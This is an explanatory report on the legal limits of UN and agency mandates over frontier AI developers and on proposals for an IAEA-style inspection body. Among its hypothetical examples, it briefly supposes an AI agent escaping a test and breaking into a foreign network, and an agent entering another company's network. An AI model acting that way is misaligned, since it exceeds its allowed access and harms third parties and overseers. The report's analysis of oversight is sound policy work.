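# The United Nations and frontier AI: why no international body has a mandate to oversee the most capable models

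## What a UN mandate is and what overseeing frontier AI would require

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states founded by a 1945 treaty, the UN Charter. The wider UN system includes agencies for health, labour, aviation, telecommunications and other fields. Many of these bodies work on artificial intelligence (AI) by publishing ethical principles, agreeing technical standards, training officials and holding conferences. None of them has authority over the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. No UN official can enter these companies' data centres, demand their test results or order them to stop. The companies are few, mostly in the United States and China, and they decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, subject to any rules their own governments impose.

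In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss it (resolution 79/325). The UN therefore has some mandate on AI, but not one to oversee the developers. This is partly because of the law of international organisations and partly because of how companies build and use frontier models.

### Where a mandate comes from

In the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres defined a mandate as "a request or directive for action" contained in the Charter or a decision of member states. That definition doesn't include the powers needed to carry out the task. Oversight requires both, so here a mandate means a task and the powers to carry it out, which member states give to an international body in a treaty or resolution.

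The difference matters because states assign tasks freely. By the UN's count, its main political organs have issued mandates in more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946. Many come without new funding. In 2024, more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", and such resolutions are over four times as common as in 2000. A UN body can therefore hold an AI mandate in the UN's sense without having the staff or authority to inspect a laboratory.

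Only states can create or change a UN mandate. In March 2026 they agreed, in the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), that decisions on mandates are their "exclusive prerogative". The Secretary-General can propose an AI inspectorate but cannot create one. A mandate stays in force until the responsible body has carried it out or its term ends, unless states change or retire it.

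International law leaves some room for an organization's powers to grow beyond the text of its founding treaty. In 1948, after UN agents were killed and injured in the field, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could itself bring a claim against the state responsible. The Charter does not state such a power, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that the UN had it. The court reasoned that states had given the UN work that required sending agents to dangerous places, and that the agents could not do their job properly without the UN's protection. The UN also could not function if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. The power to claim therefore belonged to the UN "by necessary implication", as "essential to the performance of its duties". The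 judges were unanimous on claims for damage to the UN itself and split eleven to four on claims for damage to the victims. The court's summary of the case adds that the UN is "certainly not a super-state".

An international body can claim implied powers only on the basis of a duty that states have already assigned to it. If a treaty gave a body the duty to verify a limit on the size of AI models, that body could plausibly claim an implied power to keep a register of data centres, even if the treaty never mentioned one. A body whose duty is to discuss AI could not make that claim, because governments can discuss AI without inspecting anything.

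The International Court of Justice applied this limit strictly in a case involving the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1993 the WHO's governing assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO is a specialised agency, meaning an organisation with its own founding treaty and an agreement linking it to the UN. Such an agency may ask the Court only legal questions that fall within the scope of its activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. They accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but found that the legality of using them was outside its scope because it would have to do the same work whether their use was lawful or not.

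The WHO assembly had argued that because no health service can cope with a nuclear explosion, the only remedy is to prevent one. The judges answered that the WHO could take only those preventive measures that fall within the functions in its founding treaty. They wrote that international organisations, unlike states, lack general competence and have only the powers their creators gave them, a rule lawyers call the principle of speciality. A majority of the WHO's members had voted for the question, but a procedurally correct vote cannot supply a power that the organisation lacks. The judges also held that armaments are a matter for the UN itself and not for its agencies. The Court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly, on the same day that it declined the WHO's.

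Three judges disagreed, and the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) summarises their reasons. Judge Weeramantry thought the question was entirely proper for the WHO because he regarded planning and prevention as part of any health authority's work. Judge Shahabuddeen thought the majority had misread the question. He found it more reasonable to read the WHO as asking whether such an act would breach a member's obligations under the WHO's constitution.

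The case settled only what an agency may ask the Court, but its reasoning applies fairly directly to inspections and AI. A labour agency can study the jobs that AI displaces without gaining authority over how companies train the models. Its members could grant that authority by amending its founding treaty. A settled practice showing that they agreed on a wider reading of the treaty might also be enough, but the judges looked for such a practice at the WHO and found none.

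### What each UN organ can do

Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, has mostly advisory powers. Articles 10 to 14 allow it to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, start studies and make recommendations. It also approves the budget and may set up subsidiary bodies, so it can create an expert panel, pay for it and ask it for reports. It could even set up an office to test AI models, but the office could test only by invitation, because no Assembly resolution can oblige the United States or China to let testers into a laboratory.

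The Security Council can bind states because all UN members agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out its decisions. Before it can impose measures under Chapter VII, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The measures range from cutting trade and communications (Article 41) to armed force (Article 42). The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and nothing in its text would stop the Council from finding that an AI system is one, for example if the system were disabling power grids in several countries.

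The voting rule is the larger obstacle. A decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each could block a binding measure against a developer from its own country.

Specialised agencies act under their own founding treaties, so their powers differ. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for instance, sets standards under a convention that nearly every state has joined. Article 59 of the United Nations Charter allows the UN to start negotiations among states to create a new agency. The Economic and Social Council, which has 54 elected members, may also prepare draft treaties and call conferences. An AI agency could begin either way, but its founding treaty would bind only the states that chose to join.

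### Domestic jurisdiction and the route to companies

Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. A company training a model in its home country, under that country's law, looks like a clear example. The article expressly exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and a state can also lift the bar for a given subject by consenting to a treaty. Many governments, for example, admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to nuclear plants on their own soil to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

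Even with a treaty, the duties would normally fall on states. Governments would agree on rules, and each would then have to ratify the treaty and pass a law binding the companies in its territory. If the state that hosts a developer never ratified the treaty, the developer would have no duty to follow its rules. If the state ratified it but passed a weak law, the international body could complain to the government but would have no direct authority over the company.

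This arrangement fits AI less well than nuclear weapons, because governments run nuclear weapons programmes. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) noted that UN membership is limited to states, which excludes the companies that control AI systems. They did not think this ruled out a UN role, since private companies are also the main emitters of carbon dioxide and states have still built a large body of climate agreements. They suggested that the UN draft guidelines for national laws and help governments align their penalties, such as fines tied to revenue, blocked services and export controls on chips for repeat offenders.

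The UN could also bypass the chain by asking companies for access. In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, proposed a small UN evaluation unit. Developers would extend to it the voluntary testing agreements they already have with the British and American governments. Accascina argued that this would benefit them because a UN credential would count in more markets than a British or American one. He may be right, and the plan needs no treaty. But because access would be voluntary, companies could choose what the testers see and when they leave.

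### The life of a frontier model

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models today, but there is no agreed test for which models qualify. Hausenloy and Dennis explained that people sometimes use the amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability because it is measurable, though the link between the two could weaken as algorithms become more efficient.

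Overseeing frontier AI would start with hardware. A developer needs a data centre full of specialised chips, and only a few countries are part of the supply chain for those chips. Large training runs also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. An overseer could track chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium, or ask for access to data centres. This would help it identify who can train a large model, but it would learn little about what the model will do.

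During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts it until it performs well. An overseer could require developers to give notice of any training run above a certain size, or to get permission for it. The advantage of such a rule is that it applies before a dangerous ability exists. However, the overseer would have to guess what the model will be able to do, because new abilities can appear that nobody predicted, including the developer.

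Testing comes next, although in practice it overlaps with training. Evaluators prompt the model to see what it can do and how it behaves under pressure. Outsiders can take part if they have access. Hausenloy and Dennis listed two weaknesses that an international tester would inherit or have to remedy: tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot prove that a model has none, and companies that test their own products have a conflict of interest.

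A developer may then use the model inside the company for coding, experiments or designing the next model. This internal deployment is easy to overlook. Hausenloy and Dennis, for example, divided a model's life into development and deployment, but defined deployment as bringing a model to market, so internal use fits neither stage. Rules about products mostly don't apply to it, because the company sells nothing and no outside customer sees the model. An overseer would need a standing right to information, or staff on the premises, to know about internal deployment at all.

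Governments can act most easily at the point of release, because they control their own markets and exports. In 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it, as PassBlue recounted. After release, the developer can still change the model or switch it off if users reach it through the developer's servers. But if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them across borders and strip out the safeguards, and no authority can recall them.

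After release, and sometimes before it, models act online as agents that browse, send messages, write and run software, and operate other programs. This was new in 2023, when Hausenloy and Dennis illustrated it with shopping and email, but it is now an ordinary way to use a frontier model. An overseer at this stage could collect reports of harm, trace an agent to its operator and press for a shutdown. It would be acting after the harm had occurred, often in a country other than the developer's.

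A body that deals only with released products intervenes late. The earlier it acts, the more access it needs to private premises and commercial secrets, and the less it can achieve through recommendations.

### Seven oversight functions

International bodies in other fields rarely do everything that "oversight" suggests. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which more than 40 UN entities helped prepare, separates research and consensus-building from standard-setting, monitoring and enforcement. A slightly finer division is useful for frontier models. Two of the examples below are hypothetical.

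| Function | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Gathering what researchers know about abilities and risks, and how sure they are | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for climate science |
| Setting standards | Writing the rules or technical norms that developers should meet | ICAO writes aviation standards, which states apply at home |
| Testing models | Examining a model directly for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements |
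| Reporting incidents | Passing news of accidents, break-ins and near misses to those who need it | Hypothetical: a developer informs a shared registry that its agent entered a foreign company's network |
| Verifying compliance | Checking, by means other than a party's own word, that it keeps a commitment | IAEA inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material |
| Enforcing rules | Imposing a cost on those who break them | States can close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification |
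| Responding to emergencies | Acting together, quickly, to contain harm that is under way | Hypothetical: several governments order the shutdown of a model that is attacking hospitals |

These functions require very different powers. Assessing evidence requires almost none. The IPCC has no founding treaty and a small budget (about $6 million in 2022, according to Hausenloy and Dennis), and its influence comes from the quality of its reviews. A General Assembly resolution is enough to set up a similar body. Setting standards requires only agreement, but agreement is slow. ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, by which time a frontier model is long out of date.

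Testing a model requires access to it, which somebody has to grant or compel. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) includes a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" among the results governments should aim for. Shared methods would help testers in different countries compare results, but would not on their own give them access to a model.

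Verification means checking whether a company or state has kept a promise, whereas testing measures what a model can do. The promise might be that it has trained nothing above an agreed size, or that the model in use is the one that was tested. Verification requires a promise precise enough to check, and Hausenloy and Dennis saw no consensus in 2023 on what the standards for AI systems should be. Enforcement depends on verification, because states are unlikely to punish a breach that nobody can establish. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination pointed to the audits and inspections that UN bodies use in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, but warned that AI is more decentralised than any of these.

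### Three readings of "no mandate"

UN agencies work on AI under their existing remits, and resolution 79/325 created two UN bodies that deal only with AI, so the claim that the UN has no AI mandate at all is literally false. In a more careful early version of the claim, Hausenloy and Dennis wrote in 2023 that foundation models are developed "entirely outside of the UN system" and that the Charter holds "no immediate mandate" to address AI as such. Both points were fair, but the second proves little, because the Charter does not mention civil aviation or the climate either, and states have given international bodies work on both.

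According to the same paper, Guterres made a counter-argument, reading the Charter's concern for "succeeding generations" as a mandate to address risks to human existence. The full phrase in the preamble is about saving those generations "from the scourge of war", and even on a generous reading it states only a purpose. That purpose supports debate, studies and recommendations on AI, and the Security Council could act if an AI system threatened international peace. But on the reasoning of 1949 and 1996, a purpose in the preamble does not confer a power to inspect companies.

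The narrower claim that the UN has no comprehensive AI mandate is true. The General Assembly may discuss all aspects of AI, but no UN body is responsible for the whole subject. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, existing instruments reflect the specific mandates of the system's many entities, some of them cutting across sectors and others confined to one. The gaps between them are a coordination problem, but better coordination would not solve the problem of frontier models, because agencies that each lack the power to inspect a developer would still lack it when working together.

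No UN body has a mandate over frontier AI developers. In an opinion piece for PassBlue, Accascina writes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work or an arrangement for evaluating training runs, and that countries share no system for reporting incidents. This description fits the legal position. The General Assembly can only recommend, the Security Council acts only on threats to peace and subject to the veto, and the agencies are confined to their own fields. Accascina's evaluation unit would supply one of the missing functions, testing, for as long as the companies agreed to it. Power to compel an inspection or halt a training run would have to come from a treaty that the host states accept, or from a Security Council decision that they choose not to veto.

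## How existing UN agencies took up AI, and why frontier models fall outside their remits

UN bodies took up AI one at a time from about 2017, as the technology reached their fields. In June of that year the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the specialised agency for telecommunications and digital technology, held the first AI for Good summit in Geneva to look for practical uses of AI in areas such as health and disaster relief. The summit became an annual event with a year-round programme. In 2025 it and a parallel forum drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries, according to *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the ITU's report to its governing council on its AI work.

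Geneva also hosts talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. A group of government experts has held these talks since November 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, among them that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a binding rule, and the first eight years of meetings produced none. The talks also don't cover a frontier model that helps an army write software or summarise intelligence, unless somebody builds it into a system that picks targets.

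Guterres tried a broader approach in 2018 with a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the panel's report, called for AI systems whose decisions people can explain, and for audits and certification to check them against engineering and ethical standards. That came close to proposing oversight, but the panel could only advise. It proposed three designs for international cooperation on digital technology and left governments to choose among them.

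### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's specialised agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It sets out values and principles, including human rights, proportionality and human oversight, and applies them to eleven policy areas, including data, health and the environment. Under the Recommendation, governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems and give people a remedy for harm. They should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and humans should keep the final say in life-and-death decisions.

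The Recommendation covers the whole life of an AI system, starting with research and design, so its scope includes training runs and internal deployment. But it was completed a year before ChatGPT appeared and contains nothing specific to very capable models. It sets no threshold of size or ability and does not require anyone to report a training run.

UNESCO's recommendation on AI is also not binding. Under Article IV(4) of UNESCO's founding treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a simple majority of members can adopt a recommendation, as was already the case in the 1946 text. A convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. Members chose the weaker form for AI, so their only firm duties are procedural. They must submit the text to their national authorities and, under Article VIII, report periodically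 on the action they have taken.

Those reports are due every four years for the AI Recommendation. UNESCO also offers a readiness assessment, which dozens of governments have used to review their own laws, institutions and skills. Neither the reports nor the assessment involves examining a model. In February 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce, signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation in their work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them.

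The 193 UNESCO members that adopted the Recommendation were not the same 193 states that belong to the UN. They did not include the United States, where most of the leading frontier developers have their headquarters. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and had no vote on the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### The ITU's standards

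The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does more AI work than any other UN agency. Its March 2026 report lists over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. Many concern network tasks such as automating 5G systems, predicting call quality and monitoring the radio spectrum. Newer projects deal with the security and identity of AI agents. ITU standards are voluntary unless a government or a buyer makes them compulsory.

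Two ITU standards apply directly to foundation models. *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), numbered F.748.44, covers benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Its table of contents lists chapters on understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, but none on dangerous abilities. A companion standard followed in December 2025. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, an assessor works out what needs testing, prepares the data and test environment, runs the tests, analyses the results and may publish them. The criteria include accuracy, reliability and security, and security includes how well a model withstands hostile inputs.

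These standards are for people who build or buy AI products. The ITU says it aims to guide industry in "scientifically testing and selecting foundation model products". A developer could follow both standards without testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. ITU members could add such tests to a later standard, but developers would still decide whether to run them and whether to share the results.

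Suppliers still have a commercial reason to follow voluntary standards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from the July 2026 summit that backers of the benchmark standard are turning it into a testing system that they call global public infrastructure. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads that effort. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, said at the summit that recognised standards bring credibility and access to markets. This incentive works best for released products, since a model that a company keeps for itself needs no market access.

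ITU members set the limits of the agency's AI work in Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). They told the agency to act "within its mandate and core competencies" and to concentrate on using AI to make telecommunications more efficient and on building networks that can support AI. The standards for foundation models already stretch these limits a little. The agency published them, including a test of machine reasoning, through its series on multimedia services.

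### The white paper of 2024

By 2023 so many UN entities were working on AI that their heads asked for an inventory. In response, an inter-agency group led by the ITU and UNESCO wrote the white paper on AI governance that the previous section used for its list of oversight functions. The paper draws on survey answers from 45 entities and ten interviews, and was written partly as a contribution to the High-level Advisory Body, the expert group on AI that Guterres convened that year. The inter-agency group identified more than 50 instruments in the UN system that deal with AI or could apply to it, including human rights law, ethical principles and technical standards.

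On that basis the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommended building on what exists. It said agencies should present their instruments to governments as "a combined toolbox" and keep working as a network. Guidance for individual sectors should be central, because health, labour and transport have different needs. The paper also noted that states negotiate new international law more slowly than the technology develops, which is a fair argument for using old instruments where they fit.

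One weakness of its method is that the agencies were in effect assessing themselves, and each had some interest in finding its own mandate useful. The number of instruments is also a poor measure of coverage. Fifty instruments may apply to a hospital's diagnostic software while none gives anyone the right to see how a company trained the model it runs on.

The group was more cautious about inspection, because AI is more decentralised than aviation, shipping or nuclear energy. Every airliner and merchant ship is registered with a state, and inspectors can weigh uranium, but software spreads by copying and is adapted by thousands of organisations. This reasoning is convincing for AI as a whole but weaker for frontier training runs, which are easier to find than most AI activity.

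The UN system had 729 AI projects in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier, according to the ITU report. The inter-agency group now includes more than 60 entities. Most of the projects use AI for tasks such as warning people of floods or advising farmers.

### One training run and seven treaties

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model in a Texas data centre. A nuclear plant supplies some of the electricity, and contractors in Kenya label some of the data. The finished model turns out to be good at virology. For the first few months, the company uses it only internally, to write software and run experiments. The table shows what each of six agencies could do about this training run, and what could be done under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons.

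| Body or treaty | What it could lawfully do | Legal basis | Where its reach stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Recommend test methods and security standards | Constitution, Articles 1 and 17 | The company may ignore them, and ITU staff have no right of entry |
| UNESCO | Recommend ethical rules, ask governments for reports, draft a convention | Constitution, Articles I, IV(4) and VIII | A convention would bind only states that ratify it |
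| IAEA | Check the power plant's nuclear fuel, if the plant is on the American list of eligible sites | Statute, Articles III.A.5 and XII | The data centre is not a nuclear facility |
| WHO | Advise on medical uses, prepare for outbreaks | Constitution, Articles 2 and 21 to 23 | Its binding regulations cover a fixed list of health subjects |
| ICAO | Set standards for AI in aircraft and air traffic control | Chicago Convention, Articles 37, 38 and 54 | Nothing applies until somebody puts the model to use in aviation |
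| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Set standards for the labellers' and engineers' working conditions, hear complaints | Constitution, Articles 19, 22, 24 and 26 | Conventions bind only states that ratify them |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Require the United States to prevent weapons development on its territory | Articles I, IV, V and VI | The treaty has no inspectors |

The IAEA has the strongest inspection powers of the seven. Article XII of its statute entitles inspectors to go anywhere, see any data and question anyone involved with the material under safeguards, the agency's checks on nuclear material. Under Article III.A.5 a state may ask the agency to apply safeguards to any of its activities "in the field of atomic energy", but training a language model is not such an activity, even if it runs on nuclear electricity. Inspectors could account for the uranium in a reactor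 that powers a data centre, but they could not inspect the data centre. In the United States they would need an invitation even to inspect the reactor, because the country is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and opens its civil plants to inspection voluntarily. Because the agency's remit is limited to atomic energy, people who want its methods applied to AI mostly propose a new body modelled on it.

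The WHO's advantage is that regulations its assembly adopts under Article 21 bind every member that does not opt out within a set time, without waiting for ratifications. The article lists the permitted subjects: quarantine, the naming of diseases, diagnostic methods, and the safety and labelling of medicines and similar products. Diagnostic software might fit a broad reading of that list, but the training of a general model would not. So far the WHO has only issued advice on AI. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in both text and images, makes recommendations to developers as well as governments, all of them about health care.

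The model's skill in virology does little to give the WHO authority over its training. The WHO could prepare for an engineered outbreak and help fight one. But under the reasoning of the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, it would have to do that work whether or not the training had been lawful, so preparing for the harm would not give it authority over the training. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO, which distances the agency further from most frontier developers.

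The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to addressing the danger itself. Article I bars its parties from ever developing or acquiring germ weapons, but it does not forbid training an AI model, which is not itself a germ weapon. Article IV is more promising because it requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory. A lawyer could argue that the American government would breach this duty if it knowingly let a company release a model that walks users through making one. The argument seems reasonable, but no institution exists to test it. A small support unit in Geneva serves the treaty's meetings and has no power to investigate. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A party that suspects a breach can complain under Article VI to the Security Council, where the United States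 has a veto.

The ILO could help the contractors in Kenya, because their hours, pay and exposure to disturbing material are ordinary labour questions. Trade unions can bring complaints to it under Article 24, whereas most of these treaties give only governments a route to an international body. But the complaint would concern how a state treats workers under a convention it has ratified, so the procedure wouldn't reveal what the model can do.

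### What ITU members decided in 2026

The ITU's members had a chance to widen or narrow its work on AI in November 2026, when their Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha. The conference, the agency's highest decision-making body, meets every four years and can revise Resolution 214, which covers AI. A week before it opened, telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski described six proposals to revise the resolution in a CircleID article, *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. He called five of them modest. Those five came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

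The American proposal was the exception. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" in the resolution with "super intelligence", the US administration's new name for AI of all kinds, and removed references to shared concerns. It would also have barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The United States and Canada had helped to draft the original resolution in 2022. The ITU had no power to oversee AI, so the ban would not have removed any, but it could have hampered the agency's training for officials on AI governance, and perhaps its work as part of the joint secretariat of the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI.

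The conference closed on 27 November. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists three agreed priorities on AI: secure and interoperable use, international standards and good practice that make networks more efficient and resilient, and skills for developing countries. All three fit within the limits set in 2022. They would also be compatible with the American proposal, so it is unclear from the list whether any of that proposal made it into the final text. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 158 of the 179 states present signed the Final Acts, and the ITU released the provisional text only to authorised users.

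Four months earlier the ITU had also opened a channel to the companies by convening the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs were President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The members include people who help to run frontier laboratories. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) named Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, along with the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and the president of Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that Google is represented too.

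The AI for Good Global Commission describes its work as convening, examining and advocating. It meets once a year at the summit and issues calls to action, which are short statements of shared priorities with projects attached. One of its three themes is trust, under which it will examine what level of intervention responsible AI development needs. It could therefore recommend oversight of developers, but it could not carry out that oversight because it has no power to make rules or demand information. A company that joins does not have to disclose anything about its models. At the first meeting, the commissioners called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

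The Commission's membership drew immediate criticism. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) announced an open letter in which more than 45 civil society organisations and experts asked for seats for civil society and academia. Stokel-Walker pointed out that the American and Chinese governments were also absent. Any binding rule on frontier developers would need the consent of these two governments most. The ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said at the summit that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The Commission is modelled on an ITU and UNESCO broadband body founded in 2010. After more than 15 years of that body's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

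### Whether the sector mandates add up

Many people who work on AI governance think the UN needs no general power over AI, because the harm occurs when AI is used and each use belongs to a sector. On this view, the WHO should deal with medical AI and ICAO with AI in the cockpit, since they know what a safe diagnosis or a safe landing looks like and a new AI agency would not. The white paper also prefers sector guidance. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly favours a limited role for the UN. Stokel-Walker reported that Schüür thinks national governments should handle what they can, and the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

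The view that AI can be regulated sector by sector is largely right for released products, and sector regulators can also influence development to some extent. An aviation authority can refuse to approve an AI system for airlines until the company selling it shows how it trained and tested the system. ICAO standards could make that requirement the same in most countries, and health regulators could impose a similar one on medical software.

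This leverage depends on the company wanting the approval. Frontier developers sell general-purpose models to offices, programmers and the public, and can leave cockpit systems to other companies. If they do seek approval, the regulator examines one version of the model set up for one task. It will check whether the system misreads an instrument, but has no reason to test whether the same model can write malicious software, and might well exceed its remit if it did.

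During training there is no use to regulate yet, and the same run may produce a model that can give medical advice, write software and hack computers skilfully. Schüür's example of incident monitoring has the same difficulty. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign network, no agency in the table has a duty to collect the report, because the incident is neither an aviation incident nor a disease outbreak. Rules for uses may be enough if frontier models are dangerous only when people use them badly, but they come too late if a model can do serious damage from inside the laboratory or if thieves can steal it before release.

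Internal deployment is the hardest case for the sector view, because it involves no patient or passenger and no product for a regulator to approve. But the company's offices are a workplace, and the ILO has interpreted its authority over workplaces broadly before. In 1993 its members adopted a convention on major industrial accidents that protects the public as well as workers. Under it, a site that holds more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance must notify the authorities, assess its risks and plan for emergencies. A similar convention could apply to data centres above a set computing capacity, and it would cover a model before anyone outside the company had used it.

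The ILO's 1993 convention cannot cover frontier AI models because it defines hazards by the properties of chemicals. A new convention would need two thirds of the votes at the ILO's conference, where employers' delegates hold a quarter of the seats. Some governments would also object that a runaway model is not a labour question. A new convention would bind only the states that ratified it, and neither the United States nor China has ratified the 1993 one.

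## Proposals for an international AI agency and what states agreed instead, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, several prominent people proposed creating an agency that could supervise the training of frontier models, which no existing agency could do. Their usual template was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far beyond human-level AI. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models.

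The agency would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and smaller ones would not need licences or audits. The founders thought the models of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so by their own account the agency would not yet have had anything to inspect. They expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries to follow. Hausenloy and Dennis noted a common suspicion that companies talk about extreme risks to advertise the power of their products or to distract from present harms. They also pointed out that several of the companies' founders had warned about AI before starting them.

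At the Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain convened on 18 July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body. The *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) name three very different models for it: the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC. The new body would do more than review research, since it would help to run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". As an immediate step, Guterres promised only an advisory board that would set out the options by the end of the year, according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*.

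### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA's safeguards are essentially an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and keeps accounts of every gain, loss and transfer. Inspectors check the accounts by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples, and cameras and seals cover the time between visits. The safeguards are meant to detect promptly the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a state breaks its commitments, the agency can refer the case to the Security Council.

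States accept these checks as part of a bargain that gives them help with nuclear power, medicine and farming. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. A known weakness of the system is that audits of declared material won't find a secret site. The IAEA began to use intelligence from governments after the 1991 Gulf War exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

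Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material, since inspectors could track them. Trager and colleagues suggested a registry that would give each AI chip a unique identity and record its owner. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described inspections of large data centres as partly analogous to nuclear safeguards, and thought automated monitoring might let inspectors examine a training run closely without learning its secrets. Any inventory of chips would be far from complete at first because, as Hausenloy and Dennis noted, chips were on sale around the world in 2023 and nobody tracked them.

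Inspectors would also learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. The same thousand chips can be used to forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or help train a frontier model. And while a bomb always needs about the same amount of plutonium, the cost of the computing needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that it falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for about $1 million in four years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more and more ordinary computer users, or accept that dangerous models could be trained below the threshold.

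The nuclear comparison fails almost completely for model weights. Nuclear accounting works because stolen uranium is missing from the inventory, whereas a thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place. Running the stolen model also takes much less computing power than training it did, as Trager and colleagues pointed out. An agency could set security rules for weights and check that companies follow them, but it could not confirm by counting that no one had taken a copy.

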